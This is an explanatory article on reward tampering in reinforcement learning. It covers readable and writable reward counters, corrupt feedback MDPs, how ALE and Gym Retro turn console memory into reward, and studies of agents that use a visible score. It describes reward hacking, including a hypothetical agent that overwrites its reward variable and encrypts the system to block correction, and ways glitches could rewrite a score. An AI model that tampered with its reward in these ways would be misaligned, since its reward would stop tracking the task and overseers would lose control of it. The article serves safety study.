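# Reward counters in readable memory and the risk of reward tampering

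## Reward, memory, and the difference between reading and writing

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the *agent* learns by trial and error to increase a number called the *reward*. Everything the agent acts on is its *environment*. In many environments, such as emulated video games, the reward comes from a running score stored in ordinary computer memory, at a location called the *reward counter*. Sometimes the agent can observe this counter, and sometimes its actions can change it. An agent that can change the counter may be able to raise its reward without doing its task, which AI safety researchers call *reward tampering*. An agent that can only observe the counter cannot do this, and much of the subject depends on distinguishing these two situations.

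### The reinforcement-learning loop

Consider a robot that learns to clean an office floor. At each time step $t$, the environment has a *state* $S_t$, which includes the robot's position, which patches of floor are dirty, and the battery's charge. The robot receives an *observation*, usually a partial view of the state such as a camera image, and takes an *action* $A_t$, like rolling forward or switching on the brush. One step later, the environment is in a new state and the learning algorithm receives a reward $R_{t+1}$, which is a single number. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed so far. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

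More exactly, training aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards up to the end of an episode (one cleaning shift, for example):

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

Many algorithms also discount rewards, multiplying each one by a factor that gets smaller the further in the future it comes. Either way, a robot with a high return will cross a clean corridor that gives no reward to reach a dirty room at the other end.

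The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Its core is a function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and reward $r$. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, draws the agent and the environment as two boxes. One arrow carries actions to the environment, and two separate arrows carry states and rewards back. The chapter places the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". It also grants that a real robot presumably computes its rewards somewhere inside its own body. The separate reward arrow is therefore a modelling convention, and whether it holds for a given machine depends on how the machine is built.

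A running program has to compute the reward that diagrams of reinforcement learning show as an arrow. Suppose the designer of the cleaning robot stores the score in one memory cell. Each time the dirt sensor registers that a patch has gone from dirty to clean, the code adds 1 to the cell. After every action, the code subtracts the cell's previous value from its current one and passes the difference to the learning algorithm as the reward. This reward tracks cleaning only as long as nothing except cleaning changes the cell.

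Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind about a platform for studying such cases, call this condition the secure feedback assumption. Their replacement for the MDP drops it. In a *corrupt feedback MDP* the designer's intended reward passes through a corruption function $c$ before the agent receives it. For plain rewards the relation is

$$\tilde{R}_{t+1} = c\big(S_{t+1}, A_t, r(S_t, A_t)\big)$$

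where $r$ gives the *true reward* and $\tilde{R}$ is the *observed reward*. If $c$ always passes the true reward through unchanged, the model collapses back into an ordinary MDP. But $c$ depends on the state, and the agent's actions influence the state, so the agent may be able to affect its own feedback. Kumar and colleagues point out that reward normally does two jobs at once: it is the yardstick for the agent's performance and also the material the agent learns from. Once the two can differ, only the true reward can serve as the yardstick. For the cleaning robot, the true reward is the number of patches it has really cleaned, and the observed reward is the change in the cell.

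### Four degrees of access

How far the robot can pull these two numbers apart depends on what it can do to the cell.

The designer may keep the cell *hidden*, so that observations don't include it and actions can change it only through cleaning. The learning algorithm still gets the reward after each step, which it needs in order to learn, but the policy chooses actions using only the camera and bumper readings.

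The cell may instead be *readable*. For example, the camera may be able to see a display of the score on the wall, or the designer may append the cell's value to the observation. The policy can then take the score into account when choosing an action, but it can still change the score only by cleaning. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows for this case, because it places the boundary between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward is produced and still face a hard problem, just as a person may understand exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

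The cell may also be *writable by side effect*, meaning that no action is intended to change the score, but an unusual sequence of ordinary actions does. Suppose the robot logs each bump against its charging dock in a fixed block of memory next to the score cell, and the code never checks whether the block is full. After enough bumps, the log overwrites the score. In the video game Super Mario World, a similar kind of bug allows certain sequences of normal moves to run arbitrary code from inside the game. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that an agent could in theory use this bug to program itself a higher score. They also called the existing examples "somewhat contrived" and thought that careful software design, such as guarding against overflows, might determine whether the problem ever matters in practice.

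Last, the cell may be *directly writable*. The designer gives the robot a general command for setting memory cells so that it can adjust its brush speed, but forgets to exclude the score. A button on the dock that adds points would also let the robot change its score directly. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a button that increments the agent's feedback score to illustrate one of the simplest forms of tampering.

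| The cell is | The robot observes | What can raise the score | Can the robot tamper with the counter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | camera and bumpers | cleaning | no |
| readable | camera, bumpers and the score | cleaning | no |
| writable by side effect | the score or not | cleaning, or an unusual run of ordinary actions | yes, if it hits on the sequence |
| directly writable | the score or not | cleaning, or a single action | yes |

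The second column of the table matters less than one might expect, because a robot that cannot see its score can still bump the dock by accident often enough to learn from it. Each bump makes the value in the cell jump, so the learning algorithm receives a large reward and strengthens whatever behaviour came just before. A robot can therefore have write access without read access, or the reverse.

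The distinction between the two writable cases is also somewhat unclear, because it depends on what counts as one action. Kumar and colleagues note that an agent may choose among high-level actions, each of which starts a long run of low-level ones. If the cleaning robot picks instructions such as "keep docking until the contacts close" and leaves the motor commands to a lower-level controller, a single choice may produce the whole run of bumps that overflows the log.

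### Tampering, gaming and wireheading

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use *reward tampering* to mean an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe a hypothetical case that closely resembles the memory cell. An automated system administrator is rewarded for how well a computer system runs. While inspecting a suspicious process, it finds a variable in memory that correlates almost perfectly with its reward. It then discovers that changing the variable raises the reward far beyond the normal range, and it encrypts the system with a secret key so that nobody can bring the variable down again. The agent does no harm by reading the variable and discovering the correlation, and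 the tampering starts when it first writes to the variable.

In *reward gaming*, the agent leaves the reward process alone and exploits a mistake in what the designer chose to reward. Everitt and Hutter give a real example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. An agent that learned from the game's points went round in a small circle, repeatedly collecting the same targets and crashing into other boats, although the aim was to win the race. The game counted those points correctly. The cleaning robot could do something similar by emptying its dustbin onto the floor and sweeping the dirt up again. Each patch does go from dirty to clean, and the cell holds the number that the code prescribes.

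Leike and colleagues group reward gaming and reward tampering under *reward hacking*, and they suggest that the two may need different remedies. A more accurate reward function can in principle fix gaming, but it would not stop a robot from overwriting the function's output. Preventing that requires protecting the software and hardware or, as Everitt and colleagues argue, designing the agent so that it has no incentive to tamper.

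*Wireheading* is the oldest and loosest of the three terms. It goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats neglected food and sleep to keep pressing a button that stimulated the brain's pleasure centre through an electrode. Everitt and Hutter treat direct changes to the reward variable as the standard case of wireheading in machines, but also count changes to the reward function. Three years later, Everitt and colleagues note that some authors use the word for tampering with the reward function's source code or its output. Kumar and colleagues use it for one of several types of tampering, in which the system learns to stimulate the reward mechanism directly. Readers of older papers have to work out from context which meaning is intended.

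None of these terms implies intent. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers with its feedback mechanism from one that merely fails to maintain it. They can measure the difference between the value written to a storage location and the value returned by the next read. By that measure, a robot that overflows its bump log by parking clumsily has corrupted its reward as much as one that overflows it because doing so earns points.

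### Which part of the reward process the agent changes

Everitt and Hutter sort these cases by the component that the agent interferes with:

- The reward function, meaning the code that turns information about the world into a number. The cleaning robot edits the line that adds 1 to the score so that it adds 100.
- The inputs to that function. The robot flicks a flap back and forth across its dirt sensor, and a single dirty patch registers as newly clean again and again.
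- The stored output. The robot writes a large number into the score cell.

Later authors classify tampering differently. The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues uses two classes. It groups tampering with the code or its output as reward function tampering and treats tampering with the inputs separately. Leike and colleagues list the code, the observations and "the machine register holding the reward signal", and add the human feedback used to train a learned reward function. Overwriting a reward counter is output tampering in the three-class scheme and reward function tampering in the two-class one.

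How long the gain from tampering lasts depends on which component the agent corrupts. Everitt and Hutter observe that corrupting the reward signal alters the reward only at the current step, whereas changing the reward function may also raise later rewards. If the cleaning robot overwrites the memory cell, it gets one large jump in reward, but the next subtraction gives zero, so it has to write a still larger number to gain again. If it edits the line of code instead, it gets a hundred points for every patch from then on. Kumar and colleagues add that the distinction vanishes if the agent corrupts the output at every step to match what a changed function would produce, because the observed reward is then the same. The distinction is mostly useful to a designer deciding what to protect, for example by showing that hiding the counter does not protect an exposed sensor.

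Input tampering is hard to separate cleanly from gaming. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering at the start of their paper, but later describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming in which the agent fools the reward function with doctored information. They count behavior as input tampering if the agent has changed the relationship between the facts and the function's input beyond the range the designer intended. Turning a camera is within that range, while taping a picture to the lens is outside it. A vacuum cleaner that earns reward for seeing no dirt and points its camera at the clean half of the room has altered nothing, and Everitt and Hutter classify this as a case of misleading observations.

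All of this depends on what the designer intended, and so does what counts as the reward function. Everitt and colleagues state that a standard MDP alone is not enough to identify reward function tampering. Someone first has to specify which part of the environment is the reward function and when it counts as working properly. In the MDP's dynamics, the robot's score cell is part of the state, like the position of a chair, and writing to it is a transition like any other.

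### From access to behaviour

Write access makes tampering possible, but according to Uesato and colleagues, whether an agent tampers depends on its capability to do so and its incentives. Everitt and colleagues judged in 2021 that agents at the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. They mentioned one possible exception, the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to generate more likes.

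Kumar and colleagues name several circumstances that affect whether an agent that can reach its reward counter will tamper with it. One is how closely the feedback mechanism is connected to the task. The cleaning robot has to dock to recharge, so a score cell beside the bump log is in far more danger than one the robot could reach only through a manoeuvre that serves no other purpose. It also matters how large and lasting the gain is, and whether the agent goes on learning while it acts, since an agent that learns only from old recordings has little or no opportunity to influence them. The agent's design matters too. A planner with an accurate model of the robot's memory can work out, before it has ever docked, that overwriting the cell yields the highest return. A learner without such a model has to discover the overflow by chance first, and some agents do not optimise the observed reward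 at all.

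## How emulated and register-based environments turn stored numbers into reward

The cleaning robot's score cell has many real counterparts, and the best known are in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which lets a learning agent play games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the paper that introduced ALE, describes a layer of code around Stella, an open-source *emulator*, a program that imitates the console's hardware on an ordinary computer. Stella runs the original games, which keep score for a human player but produce no reward, so the added layer has to find each game's score in the console's memory and convert it into a reward.

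### One brick in Breakout

In *Breakout*, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. According to the *Breakout* documentation page from the Farama Foundation, which now maintains ALE, the agent has four actions (do nothing, fire, move right and move left), and the points for a brick depend on its colour.

Suppose the ball is about to destroy a brick worth four points. The agent picks an action, and ALE passes it to the emulator as a controller input. The game's own program then runs, detects the hit, removes the brick and adds four to the score in memory. ALE reads the bytes that hold the score, converts them to a number, and subtracts the score it recorded after the previous step. The difference, 4, is the reward. The researcher's program only has to make a single function call. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* give the C++ form of this function, `act`,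 which takes an action and returns a reward.

Write $M_t$ for the contents of the console's memory after step $t$, and $\text{score}(M_t)$ for the number that ALE's code extracts from them. For most games the reward is

$$R_{t+1} = \text{score}(M_{t+1}) - \text{score}(M_t)$$

Adding up these rewards over an episode cancels the intermediate scores, so the undiscounted return is the last score minus the first. The sum includes only stored scores, not the brick itself. If a fault in the game added a thousand points to the score bytes, the agent would receive a reward of 1,000, then −1,000 if the game later restored the old number. Since version 0.8.0, from September 2022, ALE has had an optional setting that limits the size of each reward, and therefore what the agent could gain from a single jump in the score.

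ALE needs separate code for each game. Nelson (2021) explains in *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* that ALE's developers prepared every supported game by hand, 104 of them at the time, and that ALE gets rewards by reading score changes from locations specific to each game. The file listing of Docs.rs' *ale-sys 0.1.2*, a copy of ALE packaged for the programming language Rust, has one pair of files per game, from Adventure to Zaxxon, including Breakout. A general score reader would not work because the memory layout varies wildly between games, as programmers of the console explain in *What does the 128byte RAM contains when the game is running*, a discussion on the AtariAge forum. A single game may even use the same byte for different purposes on different levels.

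The bytes also need decoding. A byte consists of eight binary digits, or bits, and can represent a whole number from 0 to 255. CodeProject's *Learning Breakout From RAM Part 1* points out that a programmer may instead split it into two four-bit numbers or eight yes-or-no flags. Two four-bit numbers suit a score because each can hold one decimal digit. The Atari's processor is a variant of the 6502. The programming tutorial *9. Numbers, Bin to Dec* describes a 6502 mode called *binary-coded decimal* that adds and subtracts decimal numbers directly.

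A game that stores its score in this format keeps 47 points as 0100 0111, a 4 followed by a 7. The same byte is 71 when read as an ordinary binary number. After the player breaks a four-point brick, the byte becomes 0101 0001, which means 51 points but reads as 81. Code that subtracted one byte from the other would return a reward of 10 instead of 4. The error is larger at 99 points, where the same brick raises the score to 103. The hundreds digit goes into another byte, the original byte drops from 153 to 3, and the subtraction gives −150.

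ALE's developers have had to correct some of this hand-written code. They fixed the detection of lives in Gravitar in 2019 and the signal that ends an episode of Chopper Command in 2022. Neither bug involved the score, but the code that reads the score is part of the reward function, so a similar mistake there would give the agent the wrong reward even if the bytes in memory were correct and there had been no tampering.

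### Two ways of observing the score

The Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists three observations that ALE can give the agent: the colour picture a human player would see, a greyscale version of it, and the console's 128 bytes of RAM. The colour picture is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, with three colour values per pixel, so it contains 100,800 numbers, compared with 128 in the RAM observation.

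Both kinds of observation can reveal the score. Breakout displays it at the top of the screen, so a picture observation includes it as pixels, just as the cleaning robot's camera could see a score display on the wall. A memory observation includes the bytes from which ALE computes the reward. ALE decodes these bytes and passes the change in score to the learning algorithm. It also passes the undecoded bytes to the policy, along with the rest of memory.

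Neither screen nor memory observations come with labels. An agent that observes the screen has to learn to recognise digits if it is to use the score. An agent that observes memory has to find out which of the 128 numbers matter and how the game encodes them. Memory may also contain values that the screen never shows, such as a timer that controls when an enemy turns. Agents can learn from memory, but not necessarily quickly. The agent in *Learning Breakout From RAM Part 1* had reached a score of 40 after 54 hours of training.

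Researchers today mostly use the screen image as the observation. In 2025 the Farama Foundation cut the number of registered environments from 960 to 210, and in doing so dropped the ready-made environment names that came with memory observations. A researcher can still get the 128 bytes of memory for any game by changing one setting.

### How far the 128 bytes determine the game

Nelson shows that the RAM is not the complete state for six of the 104 games, including Breakout and Pong, although some of the literature on ALE treats it as complete. In reinforcement learning, a state has to contain enough information to determine, up to chance, how the environment will respond to any future actions. These six games use a *paddle controller*, a knob that the player turns, and the knob's position lies outside the console. ALE imitates the knob by turning it a fixed amount for each "left" or "right"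 and stores the position in its own data. For the other 98 games, which use a joystick, Nelson argues that the 128 bytes of RAM are enough, because the console has nowhere else to store data from one frame to the next.

The AtariAge programmers disagree on this last point. The console's video chip tracks the horizontal positions of moving figures with internal counters. Many games also store these positions in RAM, but some only send the chip commands to move a figure a little to the left or right, so no byte in memory holds its position. Some cartridges also contain extra memory. Nelson's results are consistent with hidden state of this kind. He counted the first 10,000 distinct states of each game with two search methods that should have agreed, but they disagreed for ten of 103 games. He treats this as a problem with the emulator's determinism, but a search that treats two different states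 as one because their RAM is identical could produce the same symptom.

This dispute matters less for the reward than it seems to. When ALE computes the reward from two successive scores that it reads from RAM, two snapshots of the 128 bytes determine the reward exactly, whatever the video chip contains. An agent that remembers its last memory observation could in principle work out the reward it has just received. Predicting the next reward is harder, because it may depend on the knob or on a figure whose position isn't stored in RAM.

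### Address files in Gym Retro

Gym Retro, a later tool from the AI company OpenAI, applies the same approach to other consoles. It differs from ALE mainly in storing the information about each game in short text files that users can edit. The Farama Foundation's *Game Integration*, the manual for Gym Retro's maintained successor, Stable Retro, describes two of these files. `data.json` names memory addresses, and `scenario.json` uses those names to define the reward and the condition that ends an episode. In an example from Gym Retro's own *Game Integration*, the reward entry contains only the variable `score`, with a weight of 1.0, so one point of score counts as one unit of reward.

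Arkanoid, a brick-breaking game similar to Breakout, shows the details such a file must record correctly. TASVideos' *RAM addresses*, a page of technical notes, documents the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) version. The first player's score starts at address 0x0370 and the second player's at 0x0376 (the prefix "0x" marks a number in base 16). Each byte holds one decimal digit. The NES processor lacks a binary-coded decimal mode, so the game uses its own routine for decimal addition.

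The game first puts new points in a second six-digit number at address 0x037c, and a routine then moves them to the score in portions. If the tens digit of this second number is not zero, the routine moves ten points. Otherwise it moves a hundred. An award of 120 points therefore reaches the score as 10, then 10, then 100. An agent rewarded for changes in the score would get three rewards for one event, perhaps on different frames.

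This also means that bytes other than the score digits need protecting. If a fault in Arkanoid wrote a large number into the waiting points, the game's normal routine would add it to the score a little at a time, and each addition would look legitimate to someone who watched only the score. A designer checking whether an agent can write to the counter therefore has to consider every memory location that feeds into it.

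The address files can contain mistakes. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for Stable Retro list corrections to the addresses of two variables in an ice hockey game, one of them a player's position. Gym Retro's developers seem to have expected such errors, since their example includes a warning about a "suspicious type" for the variable that counts lives. If the address for the score were wrong, the learning algorithm would reward the agent for changes in whatever number was stored there, such as a clock. The agent might then learn to stand still and let time pass. This would be reward gaming, because the reward process would work exactly as specified in the file.

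### Who can set memory

Both tools include a function that writes to a game's memory. ALE's developers added `setRAM` in version 0.7.0 (September 2021) and suggested that researchers use it to change how a game behaves or to study how one memory state leads to another. The same release removed the emulator's built-in cheat manager. The release notes through version 0.12.0 (May 2026) list no removal of `setRAM`. Stable Retro has a similar function called `set_value`.

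These functions are for the experimenter's program. For example, *OCAtari* (2023) presents a software package that wraps ALE and gives a program the objects in a game, such as the ball and the paddle, as well as the raw picture. Someone first has to find out which bytes describe which object. The package's test scripts help by printing the bytes whose values have changed, and by letting the user set any byte with `setRAM` and see the effect on the screen.

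Other researchers use the same technique to alter whole games. *HackAtari* (2024) describes variations that change colours, speeds or an opponent's behaviour by overwriting RAM while the game runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports more than 224 such variations across more than 33 games. Most of them make the game easier, which helps show whether a trained agent has learned the game or only a shortcut that works in the original version.

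A single write to memory may also not last. To make the "lazy" opponent in Pong, one of these variations, the experimenters had to deal with memory cells that the game constantly overwrites. Likewise, if a game copies its score into a second location for display, a write to the copy would disappear at the next refresh and never affect a reward computed from the original.

An ordinary Atari agent's score cell is readable, but the agent cannot write to it directly. The agent's policy outputs a number from 0 to 17, and each number stands for a joystick position with or without the button. No number stands for `setRAM`, even though that function may be available in the same running program. The agent could write to the cell if a designer added memory-setting to its list of actions, or if it acted by writing code that ran alongside the emulator.

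### Rewards on an output tape

An environment can also produce reward without keeping a running score. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) wanted to test how well an agent copes with a very wide range of tasks, giving simple tasks more weight. They generated the tasks by drawing short computer programs at random and treating each program as an environment.

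The programs are in BF, a minimal language with eight symbols. A BF program has a pointer to one cell of its *work tape*, a row of cells that each hold a whole number. Two symbols move the pointer left or right, and two raise or lower the number in the current cell. Two more mark the start and end of a loop. A comma reads a number from an input tape into the current cell, and a full stop copies the current cell to an output tape. Legg and Veness added a ninth symbol that writes a random number, so that some environments would involve chance.

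In each cycle, the test puts the agent's action and a history of its earlier actions on the input tape, then runs the program for at most 1,000 steps. The first number on the output tape is the reward, which the test scales to between −100 and 100, and the second is the observation. The cycle ends if the program tries to write anything more.

In the program `,.+.`, the comma reads the agent's action, the first full stop outputs it as the reward, the plus sign adds one, and the second full stop outputs the result as the observation. An agent does best by always choosing the action with the highest number. (An extra bit at the start of each program decides whether to flip the sign of all its rewards, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.) Without the plus sign, the program would output the same number twice, and the observation would reveal the reward. This would tell the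 agent little new, because Legg and Veness designed their agents to base each action on past rewards as well as past observations.

Write access is much narrower than in the Atari. The agent supplies numbers on the input tape, and only the program can write to the output tape. A number that grows too large wraps around within its own cell, so it can't spill into a neighbouring cell as the cleaning robot's bump log did. The reward limits apply whatever the program does.

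More fundamentally, reward tampering doesn't arise in these environments because a random program has no designer with a task in mind, and so no true reward from which the observed reward could depart. Suppose one of the programs kept a running total in a cell of its work tape and output that total as the reward. If an agent found an odd series of actions that sharply increased the total, it would simply be playing well. In terms of the corrupt feedback MDP, the corruption function always leaves the reward unchanged. A register world can be used to study tampering only if its designer also specifies a true reward, as Kumar and colleagues do in REALab.

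### Changing the score from the controller

Atari games have an intended way to score, so tampering is conceivable. But an agent with only a controller can't write to memory directly. Only the game's program can change the score bytes, and the agent can influence only which instructions run and with what data. To tamper, the agent needs a fault that makes the program write to those bytes, or to others used to compute them, outside the normal scoring routine.

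When a program calls a subroutine, the Atari's processor stores the return address in a *stack*, which shares the 128 bytes of memory with the game's variables. The stack normally starts at the top of memory and grows downward with each nested call. The AtariAge programmers explain that developers have to work out how deep the calls will go and reserve enough room. If they reserve too little, the stack overwrites variables, much as the robot's bump log overwrote its score. However, the programmers expect this to usually crash the game, which wouldn't help an agent get more points.

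Proving that a game has no usable fault is hard. Nelson tried every possible input from the start of each game until he had found a million distinct states. In Breakout, each state led on average to only 1.30 new ones, because many inputs have no effect or lead to the same result. Even at that rate, the search reaches a million states in fewer than 50 frames, less than a second of play. A search of that size is therefore almost no evidence about what a player could bring about in ten minutes.

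People have found similar faults in other games. In January 2014, a player called Masterjun published *Masterjun's SNES Super Mario World "arbitrary code execution, playaround" in 02:25.19*, a *tool-assisted* run of a Super Nintendo platform game. In a tool-assisted run, a person works out the controller inputs in advance using an emulator. For about the first 100 seconds, the inputs move objects into particular positions and trigger a series of glitches. These eventually make the processor jump to the wrong place and treat the controller's button presses as program instructions. From then on, whoever controls the buttons can run new code on the console. A device called TASBot played the inputs at the gaming event AGDQ 2014, which Masterjun regarded as confirmation that the method works on a real console.

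An earlier run had used the same set-up to jump to the ending. Masterjun's run was meant to show what a player can do after taking control, and it never finishes the game. Changing the score, the theoretical use that Leike and colleagues had in mind, would require only a small part of that control.

Masterjun had several advantages over a typical learning agent. TASBot could act as eight controllers at once and deliver up to 48 bytes of input per frame in this run. An Atari agent choosing among 18 actions supplies a little over four bits, roughly a ninetieth as much. Masterjun's inputs also arrived exactly when he planned them. ALE's current defaults hold each action for four frames and add *sticky actions*, which randomly replace the chosen action with the previous one a quarter of the time. If a glitch needed 20 input changes in a row, all on time, the full sequence would go through about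 once in 315 attempts. ALE's developers added this randomness to stop agents from memorising a winning sequence and ignoring the screen, but it would also hinder a memorised exploit.

Most importantly, Masterjun knew what he was trying to achieve, while an agent that learns only from reward gets no reward for a partial exploit that hasn't yet changed the score. The run shows that controller input alone can be enough to reprogram a game. But people produced it, and neither Masterjun nor Leike and colleagues report a learning agent that has done the same.

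## What an agent gains by reading the score

If the cleaning robot can read its score cell, its policy can assign one action to a score of 10 and another to a score of 40. The function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ stays the same, so the robot still has to clean to earn a point.

Seeing the score may help the robot to clean better. If the office started with 50 dirty patches, a score of 40 means that ten are left, which the robot may be unable to work out from its camera. Let $G^*$ be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve with a given observation. Then

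$$G^*_{\text{hidden}} \le G^*_{\text{readable}} \le G^*_{\text{full}}$$

where "full" means that the robot observes the entire state. The first inequality holds because a policy can always ignore the score, and the second because the score is part of the state. As long as the robot can't write to the cell, all three are returns from cleaning.

Reading the score also makes reward easier to predict. Some agents learn a *world model*, which predicts what each action will lead to, and use it to plan. If the observation includes the score's bytes, the world model doesn't need a separate part to predict reward, because the predicted change in those bytes gives the reward. Predicting that change can still be hard. In a game whose score fits into one byte, for example, to predict that the byte will rise by four, the model has to predict that the ball will hit the brick.

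An agent that has learned which byte its reward follows also knows where a write would increase that reward. Each of the Atari's 128 bytes can take 255 values other than its current one, so there are 32,640 ways to change a single byte, but this agent has only 255 of them to consider. Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical system administrator found its reward variable by this kind of correlation before it changed anything. An agent that can only move a joystick can't use this knowledge, but it could if the designer added a command for setting memory.

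### The score as a marker of progress

The inequalities above apply to the best possible policy, which training may not find. A visible score can even make a trained agent worse at its task.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found an example in Sonic the Hedgehog, a game in which the player mostly runs to the right. They trained agents on 47 levels and tested them on 11 new ones. The reward came from moving right, so the displayed score had no effect on it. Their *saliency maps*, heat maps of the parts of the picture that most affect a network's output, highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top left corner.

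The game responds to the same inputs in the same way every time, so an agent can use the timer to keep its place in a memorised run. Song and colleagues trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached a reward of 5,000 in training, the point at which they stopped training the ordinary agents. A memorised run is little use on a new level. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on the test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so chance is unlikely to explain both gains.

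In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, noticed that saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. They suggested that the agent might have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or that it might be using the score to look up its next move on a memorised route. To test whether the score mattered, they changed the displayed number during play in four ways:

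- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- freezing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected in the first 1,000 steps, usually because it died early. Atrey and colleagues single out the changes that made the score jump around as harmful to performance. This is good evidence that the policy used the score, but it doesn't show how. An agent that used the score to track its place on a route should also get lost when the score freezes. Unfamiliar sequences of digits may also have simply disrupted the network.

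The saliency maps barely changed when the agent's behaviour did, so they are poor evidence on their own. The Sonic result is more convincing because it also draws on agents trained with only the scoreboard and agents trained without it.

Ordinary play may not reveal a shortcut either. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes networks trained to imitate an expert player. Some networks received frames with added pixels at the top that encoded the expert's most likely move, while the others received random values in the same pixels. All the networks played at least as well as a human baseline, and the experimenters could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

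More recent work confirms that Atari agents rely on shortcuts, but it adds little about the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* describes agents in Pong that judge the ball's height from the position of the opponent's paddle. It also compares humans and trained agents on altered versions of 15 games. Humans improved on 13. Agents trained with IMPALA lost more than half their performance on ten, and the other standard agents did worse. However, the alterations described in its main text affect colours, layouts, hazards and opponents, not the score display. The 2019 work on Sonic and Amidar is still the most direct evidence about the score.

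Many Atari agents never see the score. The image processing in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) removes it from the picture in most games, and the agent still receives its reward from the environment.

### Agents trained on the console's memory

In *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, Sygnowski and Michalewski (2016) gave agents access to the console's memory, including the score bytes, and trained them to play Breakout, Bowling and Seaquest. In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine, shoots enemies and has to bring divers to the surface before the submarine's air runs out. The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the total reward that will follow each action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

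Sygnowski and Michalewski compared two networks that received only the game's memory with an established network that received only the screen. They also tried two networks that received both. The small memory network had two hidden layers of 128 units each, and the large one had four. The table gives each network's average game score in its best test period.

| Observation | Breakout | Seaquest | Bowling |
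|---|---|---|---|
| screen only | 213.1 | 1,808 | 54.0 |
| memory, small network | 99.6 | 1,360 | 58.3 |
| memory, large network | 178.0 | 2,680 | 66.3 |
| screen and memory, simpler network | 143.7 | 489 | not reported |
| screen and memory, deeper network | 67.6 | 1,700 | not reported |

The large memory network clearly beat the screen-only network in Seaquest but lost to it in Breakout. All the agents played Bowling poorly. Randomly switching off half the units during training, a standard way to reduce overfitting, raised the best Seaquest result to 2,805. The small network's Seaquest result also rose, to 2,064, when it held each action for eight frames instead of four.

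These figures are somewhat inflated because results varied a lot between test periods and the table shows only the best results. When Sygnowski and Michalewski retested the best Breakout networks with new random seeds, the scores were consistently about 30% lower, including for the screen-only network.

These results do not show that the agents used the score bytes. Sygnowski and Michalewski plotted the connections from each memory cell to the large network's first layer and concluded that cells 95–105 in Breakout and 90–105 in Seaquest strongly influenced play. They did not identify what those cells contain. They also did not change the score bytes to see whether the agent played differently, the test that Atrey and colleagues ran on the screen.

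Some indirect evidence suggests that the agents did not rely heavily on the score. Adding memory to the screen input gave no improvement, even though the memory included the score bytes. Sygnowski and Michalewski also concluded that their memory agents were unaware of the counters for oxygen and rescued divers in Seaquest. Agents that missed a counter they needed to survive may well have missed the score too. The score is also of limited use for Q-learning, because the network has to estimate future reward and the score records past reward. It helps only when past reward predicts future reward, as in Breakout, where a high score means that few bricks are left.

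### Reward models that watch the scoreboard

The score is much more useful to a *reward model*, a network that has to judge whether the agent has just earned a reward. Researchers train reward models for tasks in which nobody can write down a good reward function. The model usually learns from human judgements or demonstrations, and its output serves as the agent's reward.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) investigated which features of a game learned reward models depend on. They trained the models on the game's actual reward, which should be easier to learn from than noisy human judgements. In the Atari games, the input was the latest four frames, in greyscale and reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. The correct output was 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise.

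They then blurred one region of the picture at a time and measured how much the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, the ball's position mattered most, which makes sense because a ball far from the bricks can't be about to break one. In Seaquest, the score display mattered most consistently.

Michaud and colleagues traced the difference to timing. If the player scores at step 100 in Seaquest, the picture at that step already shows the new score, so the model only has to detect that the digits have changed since the previous frame, without interpreting them. In Breakout, the display doesn't change until step 101, which is too late to help the model with step 100, so the model had to rely on other parts of the picture.

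In a further test, the same reward models ran without the score display. The Breakout model still gave 0 or 1 at the right times, while the Seaquest model's output became much noisier.

Finally, they trained agents for 10 million steps with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Some agents received the game's true reward, and others received the output of a reward model that had been trained with the score visible. The table shows how much true reward each agent earned.

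| Environment | Trained on true reward | Trained on reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

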